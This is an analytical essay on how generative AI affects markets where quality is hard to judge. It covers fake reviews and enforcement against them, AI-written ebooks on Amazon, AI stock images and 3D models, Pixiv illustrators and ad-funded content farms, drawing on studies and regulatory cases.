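Suppose 11 of the 100 reviews on a page are fake, and a shopper ignores every review that looks fake to her. If her judgment is no better than chance, she might ignore 45 genuine reviews and five or six fake ones. About 11% of the remaining reviews would still be fake, and she would have about half as many reviews to inform her choice.

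People and models also make different mistakes. People were suspicious of glowing reviews and too willing to believe negative ones, so forged complaints were especially likely to fool them. The models tended to classify most reviews as real and relied on superficial features such as length. The human bias gives forgers a reason to prefer fake negative reviews, which fits Lerman and colleagues' reading of Trustpilot. However, Meng and colleagues cite a British government study which found that most fake product reviews were positive.

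Platforms can detect fake reviews better than readers can because they see more than the text. Trustpilot's software checks hundreds of data points, including signs that accounts are acting together. Such signs can expose a well-written fake if, for example, its account was opened at the same time as many others. Detectors that use only the text are less dependable. Meng and colleagues cite one specially trained detector that did well where people struggled, but also research in which detectors failed when the model that had written the text was unknown. They conclude that review sites need trustworthy proof of purchase.

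### Proof of purchase

Proof of purchase changes what a forgery costs. AI has made the text almost free, but a verified review also requires a sale.

Suppose a product sells for $20 and costs the seller $8 to make and ship, and the site takes a $3 commission. Refunding a buyer who leaves a verified five-star review costs the seller $11 plus whatever the reviewer charges. That is over 100,000 times the cost of generating the text, but it could easily be worth it for a new product. Leaving a verified one-star review on a rival's $20 product costs the full $20, and the rival keeps the profit on the sale. Verification therefore discourages attacks more than self-promotion.

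Sellers still use the refund trick. Osborne describes black markets that operate openly on platforms such as Facebook, where sellers offer free products or commissions for five-star reviews.

Hiding every unverified review would also remove many honest complaints. Within the same company, the share of one-star reviews on Trustpilot is about 26 percentage points higher among unverified reviews than among verified ones. If that gap holds across the whole site, about four in five one-star reviews are unverified. Shoppers who saw only verified reviews would see fewer fakes, but every business, including the bad ones, would look much better.

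### Removing fakes

Trustpilot reports that it removed 4.5 million fake reviews in 2024, about 7% of the 61 million posted, and 7.8 million in 2025, or 11% of 70 million. Both shares are above the roughly 6% a year that Lerman and colleagues quote from earlier reports. According to NewsIreland.EU, the company says that "bad actors" are using AI to scale up. That may be true, but a better filter would also increase removals even if the number of fakes stayed the same.

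The company also says that software makes about 90% of the removals. The share of all fakes that Trustpilot catches is a different number, and nobody knows it. If Trustpilot caught 90% of fakes in 2025, about 900,000 stayed up, or 1.4% of the reviews readers saw. If it caught half, 7.8 million stayed up, or one review in eight.

Some fake reviews get through. In *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews*, the British consumer group Which? described a business that scored 4.9 from 974 reviews, even though Trustpilot had put a warning for misleading behaviour on its page. People who had never reviewed anything else left 91% of its five-star ratings. Trustpilot told Which? that it had removed suspected fakes from the businesses involved. In March 2026, Italy's competition regulator fined Trustpilot $4.6 million, partly for not checking whether reviews were genuine and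 partly for giving customers a false picture of its services.

### The American rule

The main US remedy is a rule from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's consumer protection agency. It took effect on 21 October 2024 and bans fake reviews, reviews by insiders who don't disclose the connection, payment for positive reviews and the suppression of negative ones. Venable's *FTC Signals Heightened Enforcement of New Consumer Review Rule* (2025) puts the maximum penalty at $53,088 per violation.

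The FTC took no public action under its Consumer Reviews Rule for the first fourteen months. Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule* describes the first step, letters sent to ten unnamed companies on 22 December 2025.

The first settlement came in April 2026, with TruHeight, which sold supplements marketed as making children taller. The FTC alleged that the company's employees wrote several thousand of the five-star reviews on its website, that it gave customers free or discounted products for five-star reviews, and that automated accounts posted comments on its Facebook and Instagram pages. Even honest reviews would have been nearly useless, because no parent can tell how tall a child would have grown without the supplements.

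The settlement included a $4 million judgment, but the FTC suspended part of it because the company and its two owners couldn't pay it in full. They have to pay $750,000, according to MyChesCo's *FTC Bars TruHeight Growth Claims, Imposes $750,000 Payment*.

Suppose a fake review earns a seller $50. If he expects the maximum fine for it, a one in a thousand chance of getting caught is enough to deter him. If TruHeight's "several thousand" reviews were 3,000, its settlement came to $250 per review, and that amount also covered the claims about children's height. A seller who expected to pay $250 per review would keep faking them unless he thought he had at least a one in five chance of getting caught.

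In May 2026 the Department of Justice and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, seeking civil penalties under the Consumer Reviews Rule. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* summarises the complaint, which alleges that the firm posed as a chain of local repair businesses but employed no repair technicians. It also alleges that staff and their relatives wrote five-star reviews for the fake businesses, and that the firm bought more.

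Reviews have come up in other cases since. In October the FTC (2026) sued the operators of a government impersonation scheme, partly over fake reviews. In November the fashion retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million to settle several claims, including one that it had suppressed negative reviews (Newsroom America, 2026).

### The Rytr case

The FTC also tried to stop tools that write fake reviews. In September 2024 it published a complaint against Rytr, an AI writing service whose features included generating customer reviews. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* explains that Rytr often filled reviews with specific details the user had never supplied, and that subscribers could generate as many as they liked. Some generated hundreds or thousands. That December the agency banned Rytr from selling any review-writing service for 20 years, but it later set the order aside.

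On 22 December 2025, under a new majority, the FTC set aside the ban. Its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* explains that the agency holds a company liable for giving others the means to deceive only if the company provides deceptive marketing material itself, sells something inherently deceptive, or knows or has reason to know that a customer will use its product to deceive. The agency decided that the complaint against Rytr showed none of these. An honest customer could use the tool to draft a genuine review, and nobody had alleged that any fake review had been published. The order also quotes the agency's chairman, who had dissented in 2024, as saying that the complaint's theory would condemn makers of pencils and typewriters too.

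The comparison with pencils is imperfect, because a pencil doesn't generate details about a holiday its owner never took, and it's hard to think of an honest reason for one subscriber to need a thousand reviews. But there was a gap in the evidence, which the agency could have tried to fill by tracing some of those thousands of reviews to a website.

In the order, the agency also argued that the ban burdened AI innovation, which it had to avoid under a White House plan. Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* notes that the ten warning letters went out about 30 minutes after the order. So the agency stopped pursuing the toolmaker and warned the companies that use the reviews.

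Dropping the ban probably made little difference to the number of fake reviews, because any general chatbot can write them and a forger who lost access to Rytr could have quickly found a replacement.

### The British ban

Britain banned fake reviews and certain other review tactics in April 2025, according to The Independent's *Just Eat and Autotrader among five firms under investigation over online reviews* (2026). The regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), can now decide that a company broke the law without first going to court, and can fine it up to 10% of its global turnover (Poddar, 2026, *UK watchdog probes Autotrader, Just Eat and others over fake reviews*).

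In March 2026 the CMA opened cases against five companies: the car marketplace Autotrader, the review firm Feefo, the funeral company Dignity, the food delivery service Just Eat and the pasta maker Pasta Evangelists. Lewis Silkin's *The UK consumer law revolution* (2026) describes some of the suspicions. Dignity allegedly encouraged staff to post positive reviews of its crematoria. The CMA is also looking at whether one-star reviews that Feefo moderated were missing from Autotrader's site and star ratings. The CMA said it had not yet decided whether any of the five broke the law.

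A fine of 10% of turnover is a serious threat to a company the size of Just Eat, but a seller who can reopen under another name has much less to fear from a fine or a bad reputation.

The American and British cases are about businesses that inflated their own ratings or hid complaints. This kind of fraud is easier to trace than fake negative reviews. If a company's website has thousands of fake five-star reviews, the company is the obvious suspect, but fake one-star reviews of a restaurant could have come from any of its local competitors.

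## Self-published ebooks on Amazon

A novel is an experience good, meaning that buyers cannot judge its quality until they have read it. Amazon's free preview helps little because it covers only the opening, so an author with a weak novel needs to polish only the first chapter to make the preview appealing.

Publishing houses turn down many weak manuscripts before any shopper sees them. Kindle Direct Publishing, Amazon's self-publishing service, doesn't screen books this way, and listing one there costs almost nothing. Since September 2023 Amazon has required authors to declare AI-generated text, images and translations, though not AI help with their own writing. It doesn't show these declarations to shoppers. According to Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026), the rule's wording has stayed the same, but in 2026 Amazon capped new titles at two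 a week in each format, which still allows 104 ebooks a year.

Disappointed readers can avoid an author's next book only if they recognise the author. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, mention Coral Hart, who reportedly released more than 200 romance novels in one year under 21 pen names. She sold about 50,000 copies, or roughly 250 per title. Hart says the algorithm favours authors who publish at least one new book a month, according to Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026).

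### Three times as many books

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, counted new English-language ebooks on Amazon. Authors released about 100,000 a month from 2020 to mid-2022 and more than 300,000 a month by late 2025. To find out how many contained AI text, they ran 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 random titles through a detector made by Pangram Labs. They counted a book as an AI book if the detector flagged any of its preview, though it usually flagged all or none.

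| Year | New ebooks | Share with detected AI text | Share if all growth since 2022 came from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.29 million | about 0% | – |
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 23% | 27% |
| 2024 | 1.84 million | 34% | 30% |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 53% | 58% |

The last column estimates the number of AI books without the detector, by counting every release above the 2022 level as an AI book. The two estimates roughly agree, which suggests that the detector catches most AI books and that most AI books didn't replace human ones. The number of books without detected AI text stayed between 1.2 and 1.5 million a year.

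Comparing genres gives little support to the claim that releases grew because buyers cannot check quality. Between the busiest month of 2022 and the busiest month of 2025, releases rose 9.1-fold in travel and 5.3-fold in self-help, but only 1.6-fold in health and 1.4-fold in medical books. If the claim were right, health should have grown faster than travel, because a traveller soon finds out that a recommended restaurant has closed, while someone on a bad diet may never learn that it was bad. The evidence from AI's share of new releases is more mixed. That share was high in health and business, where readers struggle to check advice, but higher still in computing, where they can run the code.

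Readers used the AI books much less. Reimers and Waldfogel measured usage by the number of ratings a book received, projected to six years after its release. In an older sample of ebooks, ratings tracked sales fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.6 after seven months. AI books received about 61% fewer ratings than human books from the same category and month, and were rated about 0.2 stars lower. Average usage of new books fell as the share of AI books grew.

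The average quality of new books can fall without leaving readers with worse books to choose from. Suppose a category gets 1,000 new books a month and a reader considers only the best 300. If another 2,000 books arrive and most are terrible, the average drops, but a few of them may be better than the book that used to rank 300th. Reimers and Waldfogel found this pattern in categories where releases grew faster. The 200 most popular books of each month were about as popular as before, so readers who stick to bestsellers would have noticed very little. Books ranked below the top 200 were more popular than the books that used to hold those ranks.

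### The tool or the author

AI books could do badly because AI writes worse books than people do, or because weaker writers are more likely to use it. To separate these explanations, Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author. They collected every ebook published in eight narrow genres since 2008, picked more than 6,000 authors, and ran the detector on the books those authors released since 2023.

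Authors who had published nothing before 2023 used AI in more than 40% of their books, while returning authors used it in about 10%. Among the returning authors, those whose earlier books had been less popular used it more.

In 2025, AI books in this group received about 78% fewer ratings than human books, but only about 29% fewer than human books by the same author. Just under two-thirds of the gap therefore comes from which authors choose to use AI.

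The 29% penalty may also partly reflect which books are written with AI, since the comparison uses only authors who published books both with and without it, and they may save AI for the projects they care least about. The penalty was 35% in 2023, so it seems to be shrinking, probably because the tools improved. Practice doesn't appear to explain the change, because authors who had already published several AI books did not do significantly better with the next one.

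It makes no difference to a reader why a book is poor. It does matter for the quality claim, because most of the poor books seem to come from people who would have written unpopular books anyway, or none, and who can now publish one in an afternoon.

### What readers gained

Reimers and Waldfogel also estimated consumer surplus, the value readers get from books beyond what they pay for them. Their estimates have changed a lot between versions of the paper.

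In January 2026, Reimers and Waldfogel had no AI detector. They compared books from 2020–2022 with books from 2023–2025, attributed the whole difference to AI, and concluded that AI could raise surplus by a quarter to a half. *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a May summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives about 5% to 10% for similar scenarios. Their May revision added a detector and a cleaner comparison, between all of a year's books and the same year's books without the AI ones. This put the gain at 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. In the latest revision, Reimers and Waldfogel changed "Quality" in the title to "Usage" and described the gain only as modest.

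Even a 7% gain is small for a market in which the number of new books more than doubled in three years. The 2025 gain falls to 3.2% if readers swap one book for another more readily than the baseline assumes, and rises to 9.8% if they do so less readily.

The calculation could not have shown a loss, so only the size of the gain is informative. It infers how much readers like a book from how many of them read it, then adds up the value of all the books on offer. An extra book that nobody wants adds almost nothing to the total but never lowers it, because the model leaves out the effort of searching through unwanted books.

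The model also treats every sale as evidence that the buyer got something she valued, which is reasonable for a novel but much less so for a guide to herbal remedies.

### Dilution

More books can also hurt authors whose own work hasn't changed. Suppose readers of a genre spend $100,000 a year on 100 novels, so each earns $1,000. Then 100 AI novels are published, and readers spend $110,000 in total, $22,000 of it on the AI novels. The human novels now earn $880 each. Readers have more choice and the market has grown, but an author who needs $900 per book to keep writing has to quit.

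Chakrabarty and colleagues use "dilution" to mean that cheap books enter faster than sales and top ranks grow, so the average book earns less. They drew a random sample of 14,419 genre-fiction ebooks, nearly all self-published, released between January 2023 and March 2026. They had each book's full text and its daily sales up to June 2026, supplied by one of the five largest publishers. The sample left out books that never sold well enough to reach Amazon's top 1.5 million. None of the books included a disclosure of whether they contained AI text.

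The table covers each book's pre-orders and roughly its first three months on sale.

| Share of the text flagged as AI | Titles | Copies sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

The average book in the bottom row sold about half as many copies as the average book with no AI text. But the bottom row's share of all sales in the sample rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. Some of these books sold very well, and the top one brought in $643,000 from about 80,000 copies.

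The study's most striking figures are probably its least informative, because the sample contains only books released since January 2023 and so starts almost empty. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of titles selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold while revenue grew only 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling title fell by more than half. But revenue per title can fall in such a sample without AI or dilution. If 100 new books came out every quarter, each earning $1,000 in its first quarter and $200 in every later one, the 13th quarter would have 13 times as many books on sale as the first but only 3.4 times as much revenue.

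Chakrabarty and colleagues also compared books from different years over their first three months on sale, which is a fairer comparison. Revenue per book fell between 2023 and 2025 in six of eight genre groups. Among books with no AI text it fell in seven of eight, so low-earning AI books can't be the whole explanation. The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror, where AI use started latest and was least common. Revenue per book with no AI text rose by 35% in that group.

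This fits dilution, but eight genre groups is a small sample, and readers may have wanted more fantasy in 2025. Revenue per book also rose in 2024, when AI was already spreading. A wave of inexperienced human authors would lower the average too. Chakrabarty and colleagues say their comparisons are associational.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also looked at Kindle Unlimited, a subscription that costs about $12 a month and includes more than 5 million titles. Books with no AI text outsell AI-heavy ones everywhere, but their lead in sales share was 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres where more titles are in the subscription. The researchers think this is because all the books in the subscription compete for the same borrowers. Subscribers may also be more willing to try unknown authors, including ones who use AI, because they lose only a few minutes and no money if they give up on a bad novel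 after ten pages. The sales data don't separate borrowing from buying, so they can't show which explanation is right.

Dilution may also affect whether training AI on copyrighted books is fair use. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge suggested that flooding a market with substitutes could defeat a fair use defence, but noted that the authors suing Meta had brought no evidence of it. Chakrabarty and colleagues offer their study as such evidence.

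In *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’*, Rogelberg (2026) reported that AI books reduce human authors' pay. Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors who were active before AI have published more since 2024. Both can be true, since an author who earns less per book may well write more books.

### Readers who suspect AI

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) examines what readers write when they think AI wrote a book. Dibia collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers in eight categories and used a language model to score how strongly each reviewer accused the book of being written by AI.

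Only 4.4% of these critical reviews contained the accusation. The rate was 35.1% for books about generative AI and under 6% in every other category. The 35.1% comes from 13 reviews of three books, so it reflects those books more than the category.

One of the three is a self-published guide to making money with ChatGPT. It has 4.1 stars from more than 4,600 reviews, but 9 of its 18 most prominent critical reviews say or suggest that AI wrote it. Shoppers who look only at the star rating would miss these accusations. In the whole sample, books that drew such accusations ranked no lower on the bestseller lists than the others. But Dibia looked only at bestsellers, so the data would not include any book that suspicion of AI writing had kept off the lists.

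Some accusations rest on good evidence. Reviewers of one herbal guide said that the author didn't exist and that photos showed the wrong plants. Others are certainly wrong, such as two against books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Of the 36 accusations that Dibia could classify, 7 included no evidence.

Among reviews that complained strongly about shallow content, 13% of those for books about AI also blamed AI, compared with 4.4% of those for books on history, gardening and self-help. AI may have written more of the books about AI, and their readers may be better at spotting it. But a human who writes a shallow book about AI runs a bigger risk of being falsely accused of using it than one who writes a shallow book about gardening.

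Reader suspicion of AI use is a poor substitute for disclosure because it is rare even among angry reviewers and partly reflects disappointment with the book. Several reviewers independently pointing to the same fake author or faulty picture would be much better evidence than any single complaint.

### What detectors miss

Both market studies depend on Pangram's detector. In the company's own tests, version 3.3, which Chakrabarty and colleagues used, wrongly flagged 0.04% of human texts and missed 0.14% of AI texts. In Reimers and Waldfogel's data, the detector found almost no AI in nearly 10,000 books from 2020 to 2022, which suggests that false alarms are rare.

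If the detector wrongly flagged 0.04% of passages at random, a human-written novel of 200 passages would have about an 8% chance of at least one false flag. Some of the books listed as having "up to 25%" AI text may therefore have none. Random errors can't explain the books above 25%, because a 200-passage novel would need more than 50 false flags to be in that group.

That cutoff is arbitrary, but AI-heavy books make up a smaller share of sales than of titles at every cutoff Chakrabarty and colleagues tried. With a cutoff of 10%, they make up 24.9% of titles and 16.1% of sales, and with 50% they make up 15.0% and 7.9%.

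Missed AI text is a bigger worry. Dibia cites an experiment on literary prose in which leading detectors caught 97% of text from a model that had just been prompted, but only 3% of text from a model fine-tuned (given extra training) on a particular author's books. Dibia thinks commercial AI books are probably closer to the fine-tuned kind. Reimers and Waldfogel's figures suggest that most of the new AI books are not, since the share detected in 2025 was close to what the growth in releases implies. Most people who produce books very quickly probably don't fine-tune a model first.

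The most skilled AI users might evade detection, though, and their books would count as human. If those books sell well, both studies overstate how far AI books trail human ones and understate AI's share of the market. Because Reimers and Waldfogel rely on previews, they could also miss books whose authors wrote the first chapter themselves and left the rest to AI. Detectors can't identify AI's role in a book that a human wrote from an AI-planned plot.

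### Adverse selection or cheap competition

When an author quits because her income fell from $1,000 to $880, the cause might be ordinary competition or readers' inability to judge quality. If readers would still have bought the AI novels knowing what they were, she lost to cheap substitutes. If they would have preferred hers but couldn't tell the difference, she left because quality was hidden, as in Akerlof's used-car market.

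The evidence so far looks more like ordinary competition. Readers seem able to tell AI-heavy titles from human ones to some extent, since the AI-heavy ones sell half as well and are scarcer among the bestsellers. Established authors are publishing more, and the number of human books has held up. Prices have not collapsed either, since revenue in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample grew faster than copies sold. Human work has lost more ground in stock images, where buyers can see what they are getting.

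Hidden quality may still be causing some of the harm. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that AI books might sell less if shoppers knew they were made with AI, which is plausible because people tend to value work less when they believe a machine made it. They say they have no data to test this.

If adverse selection is happening, it should hurt unknown human authors most, because readers already trust well-known ones. A first-time author may write every word herself, but more than 40% of newcomers' books contain AI text, so a sensible reader will be as wary of hers as of the others. She may give up after one novel, and the figures for established authors would not include her.

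Neither study tracks these first-time authors separately, but the data to do so probably exist. Researchers could check whether new authors with no detected AI text became less likely to publish a second book after 2023, and whether the drop was larger in genres with more AI. A store could also label the AI content of a random set of titles and see how far their sales fall.

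## Stock images and 3D models: goods buyers can inspect

Stock images are ready-made pictures that businesses license for websites and advertisements. A business that needs a picture of a woman filling up her car can look through hundreds before it pays for one. Goldberg and Lam (2025) point out in *Generative AI in Equilibrium* that buyers can judge almost the whole product from a thumbnail. An illustrator therefore can't hide weak parts from buyers the way a novelist can. If AI grew fastest where buyers can't check quality, it should have spread slowly in this market.

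AI-generated images spread quickly in stock libraries. PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025) reports an outside count in which they made up nearly half of Adobe Stock's library, though Adobe disputes the share. Adobe Stock was accepting more than 29 million AI images a month in early 2025.

Buyers can't tell from a picture alone whether the scene ever happened. A photo of a flooded street is a search good for an insurance brochure, but it is closer to a credence good for a newspaper, whose readers can't tell whether the street exists. Adobe's *Generative AI content guidelines* forbid sellers to write descriptions implying that an AI image shows a real news event.

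### A library that let AI in

In December 2022 one of the largest stock image sites announced that it would accept AI images, and it put the policy into effect six months later. Sellers had to label them, and those who lied risked losing their accounts. Mainly because of copyright worries, the site kept AI out of "branded" images, meaning ones that show real brands or illustrate the news. This gave Goldberg and Lam a control group. They used search keywords such as "tennis ball" to sort 3.3 million images into 1,841 small markets, 395 of them branded. As in the Trustpilot study, they subtracted the change in the control group from the change in the markets open to AI. The two groups had followed similar trends before the announcement. The newest estimates come from Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*:

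| | All images | Human-made images only |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |
| Quality score | +10% | +2% |

Without AI, a group of keywords might have had 100 new images, 25 of which sold. That sales rate is close to the real one before AI. By these estimates, the same keywords now get 236 new images and about 45 sales. Human artists account for 85 of the images and 18 of the sales, which leaves 151 images and about 27 sales for AI. Roughly 21% of human images and 18% of AI images therefore sell. These figures are rough because the underlying percentages are averages over many markets, but they suggest that AI images sold almost as often as human ones.

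AI sellers didn't do this by charging less, because every image on the site costs the same. Buyers could also see the AI label and filter by it. *‘Buyers aren’t yet opening their wallets’* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a poll in which half of Americans said they liked a painting less after learning that AI made it. People who choose pictures for work seem to mind less.

In the 2025 version of the study, output rose by about 160% in small markets and 85% in large ones, and sales also rose more in the small ones. AI seems to have supplied niche pictures that buyers wanted but few artists had made.

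The average quality of the remaining human images went up, which suggests that the weaker sellers left, whereas in Akerlof's used-car market the good sellers leave. But sales of human images also became more concentrated among fewer artists, which Goldberg and Lam take as a sign that some of the artists who left had sold a fair amount.

Buyers can inspect each picture, but finding a good one still takes time. Designers complain in Creative Bloq's *Designers say AI is making stock image sites unusable* that they have to look through more unusable pictures than before. A designer who wants three candidates has to look at about 30 pictures if one in ten is usable, and 90 if one in thirty is. The site in the study had moderators who reviewed every upload, and in May 2025 Adobe limited uploads based on sellers' sales and past acceptance rates. Buyers were therefore not doing all the checking themselves,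 and the study can't separate the effect of their own inspection from that of the labels and moderators.

### Scoring a picture's quality

Goldberg and Lam measured a picture's quality as its predicted chance of selling. They used a Google model to turn each picture into a list of about 1,000 numbers that describe what it shows and how it looks. They then trained a second model on these numbers and the pictures' search tags, using pictures from before AI arrived, to predict which ones sold. Given one picture that sold and one that didn't, the second model scores the sold one higher about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

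This measure has the advantage of relying on buyers' choices rather than the researchers' taste. But the training pictures predate the sale of AI images, so the model had little chance to learn to mark down typical AI faults, such as a sixth finger. A picture can also score well just by resembling what used to sell.

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the method. In the 2025 version, the score rose by 0.45 from an average of 49.4, or about 1%, while the 2026 estimate is 10%. The finding on variety has changed too. In the 2025 version, AI made the images on offer more varied, whereas Goldberg reports that AI images cluster heavily around similar content and that human artists have moved into niches. The sales figures are better evidence that AI images were good enough, since buyers paid full price for pictures labeled as AI.

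### What a preview of a 3D model hides

A 3D model is a file that describes a shape as a mesh of small flat faces. Buyers include game studios, architects and owners of 3D printers. The preview is a picture of the shape with colour and lighting, and it often doesn't show the mesh. Two models of the same knight can look identical in their previews even if one has neat rows of faces that bend properly at the elbow and the other has a tangle that an animator must rebuild.

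3D printing has even stricter requirements. According to CGTrader's *3D Model Market Trends 2026* (2026), a report by one of the large 3D marketplaces, a print file must be watertight, manifold and correctly scaled. Watertight means the surface has no holes, and manifold means roughly that every edge joins exactly two faces, so the printer can distinguish inside from outside. A model with a tiny hole can look perfect on screen and still fail to print. In April 2026 a customer on the forum of Renderosity (2026), another 3D marketplace, asked the site to require sellers to show pictures of the bare mesh.

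A 3D model is a search good in its appearance, which buyers can judge before purchase, and an experience good in its structure, which they can judge only afterward. They usually learn about the structure soon, when they open the file or a print fails. A seller can make a first sale with a bad mesh, but its flaws can't stay hidden for years, as flaws in health advice can.

### Many uploads, few sales

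CGTrader reported that AI-generated 3D models made up 17.6% of uploads in the year to May 2026, but only 2.6% of purchases and 1.1% of revenue. In the last month of that year, AI's share of uploads reached 24.1%, up from 14.8% a year earlier.

The company concludes that buyers are refusing to pay for AI models. Its comparison of uploads with purchases exaggerates this, because the uploads are one year's new models, while the purchases cover every model on a site that opened in 2011. The number of listings grew by 18.5% over the year, so if 17.6% of the added listings were AI models, they made up less than 3% of the catalogue even at the end of the year. An AI model may therefore have sold about as often as the average model on the site. Comparing AI and human models uploaded in the same month would be fairer.

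AI models made up 2.6% of purchases but 1.1% of revenue, so the average AI model sold for about 40% of the price of the average human one. Buyers also complained about quality in the company's survey. Among buyers of models for screen use, 20% had tried AI models and found them not good enough, 7% used them only with heavy editing, and 5% said they worked well, so about one in six of those who had tried them was satisfied. Among buyers of models for printing, about 4% said AI worked well and 72% had not adopted it.

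The marketplace is reporting on itself and hasn't disclosed how many buyers it surveyed. In its announcement of the report, it thanks its designers and declares that "human-made work won".

The company also has a commercial interest in AI. 404 Media's *AI Generated 3D Models Flood Market, But Almost No One Is Buying* reports that the company partners with the Chinese technology firm Tencent on AI tools for 3D designers. Thacker (2025), in *Cubebrush bans AI content from its online marketplace*, adds that it runs its own AI generator and licensed its sellers' models for AI training, though it has since restricted such licensing to enterprise agreements.

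The site's search ranking may matter more than its motives. Its chief executive told 404 Media that the site favours models that sell well and get good ratings. This helps buyers but pushes new AI models down the page, so some buyers who appear to have refused them may never have seen them. Fabbaloo's *CGTrader Report Reveals 3D Model Marketplace Trends, AI Performance* (2026) notes that the big 3D sites rarely publish statistics, so there is little to compare the figures with. Other sites' rules may also have inflated the AI share of uploads. According to Thacker, by May 2025 TurboSquid barred AI models and Cubebrush hid them from search, which left their makers with fewer places to sell.

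### Was AI simply better at pictures?

By 2023, image generators could make pictures that businesses would pay for, but in 2026 many buyers of 3D models still found AI-generated ones unusable. Even The Baltic Times' promotional article *Why the AI Boom Is Making Human Creativity More Valuable, Not Less* describes a leading designer who uses AI for textures and file conversion but not for the shape itself.

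This explains why AI did better in one market than in the other, but inspection still matters. Better pictures can outsell worse ones only if buyers can tell them apart, and on the 3D site a model with a quality rating of 9 earns about seven times as much as one rated 5.

The difference in AI quality also fits the upload figures better than the growth claim does. AI made up a smaller share of uploads for 3D models than for images, even though a 3D preview hides more than a thumbnail. If hidden quality attracted AI sellers, the share for 3D models should have been larger. Costs seem to matter more. In the image study, output rose by about 145% in markets for pictures of people and 87% in other markets, even though quality improved less for pictures of people. Hiring people to pose is expensive, so AI saves more money on those pictures.

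AI-generated models rose from about 1% to 3.5% of purchases on the 3D site during the year. Better tools or the growing number of AI-generated models on sale could explain the rise. A cleaner test would be to show buyers the bare mesh on a random half of listings. If AI-generated models sold worse on those listings, the ordinary previews had been hiding their faults.

### Harm to artists and harm to buyers

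Artists can lose a lot to AI even when buyers know exactly what they are getting. Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime and manga art, is a good place to see this because viewing illustrations there is free. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, compared illustrators and comic artists on the site after the release on 3 October 2022 of NovelAI, an image generator that was unusually good at this style. Comic artists were less exposed because a comic's characters must look the same in every panel. In November 2022, about 22% of new illustrations were AI-generated, against 4% of comics.

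Illustrators already on the site uploaded about 10% less than they would have if they had followed the comic artists' trend, and those who linked to shops or paid subscriptions uploaded 14% less. Bookmarks, which viewers use to save pictures they like, fell by about 30% per illustration. The drop was largest for franchises with the most AI pictures relative to earlier human output, such as *Genshin Impact*. The data cover only six months after the launch, and some viewers may have moved from illustrations to comics, in which case the gap between the two would be larger than the illustrators' loss.

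Deception is an unlikely cause of the losses. According to *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (2024), Pixiv began requiring artists to declare AI work in late October 2022 and ranked it separately from human work. Some people surely cheated, but Pixiv ran a detector and users reported suspicious pictures. The losses continued through March 2023, long after the labels appeared. In their first three months, AI illustrations received about 63 bookmarks a month and human ones 75, so viewers seem to have liked the AI pictures nearly as much.

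This is crowding out, in which human sellers lose customers or attention to AI work. It can happen without deception, as when an illustrator loses a third of her audience to pictures that everyone knows are AI, and buyers can be deceived without any human seller losing a sale. Falling human output and falling sales of human-made books are therefore poor evidence for the quality claim.

The remedies differ too, because certification and liability protect buyers but do little for an illustrator whose audience already knows which pictures are AI-generated. Kim and colleagues suggest separate pages for human work and limits on mass uploading. Illustrators who joined Pixiv after the launch and posted mainly AI work uploaded about 15 posts a month, while established illustrators averaged fewer than two, so a limit would rarely affect human artists. Pixiv restricted large-scale uploads in May 2023,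 just after the study period.

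## Content farms and music uploads paid by traffic

A content farm is a website that publishes large amounts of cheap material to attract visitors and show them ads. It sells its visitors' attention to companies that want those visitors to buy products such as shoes or car insurance.

### A buyer who never sees the page

When someone opens a page, its code sends out an ad request, which offers the empty space to advertisers in an automated auction. Their software places bids, and the winner's ad loads a fraction of a second later, before the visitor has read the article and without anyone at the winning company having looked at the page. If the visitor sees that the article is nonsense and leaves after five seconds, the site still earns money from the ads that loaded.

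Checking every page would cost the advertiser far more than the ads do. If an ad costs $2 per thousand showings, each showing costs a fifth of a cent. An employee who earns $20 an hour and takes 30 seconds to judge a page costs about 17 cents per page, more than 80 times as much. Sales figures don't help much either, because few people buy right after seeing an ad, whether the site is good or bad. Ad space is therefore close to a credence good.

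Readers can stop visiting a site they find poor, but this matters only to sites that depend on repeat visits. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) found that sites with mostly machine-written text were less likely than other sites to offer subscriptions or other reasons to return, and seemed to earn their money from one-off visits.

### What an article has to earn

DoubleVerify, a firm that advertisers pay to check where their ads appear, studied a network of more than 200 sites that it calls AutoBait (Nagornov, Geles and Bader 2026, *Inside an AI Slop Factory*). The operators had left their instructions to AI models in the sites' public code. They told the models to make slide shows that open with the most shocking points, with headlines such as "A sore that won't heal" and pictures that must not look AI-generated.

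Each slide costs the operators about 4 cents. The longest articles have 56 slides, so each costs about $2.24. A slide can hold eight ads, so a reader who clicks through all 56 slides can see 448 ads, or more if she stays longer on a slide, because the ads refresh every few seconds.

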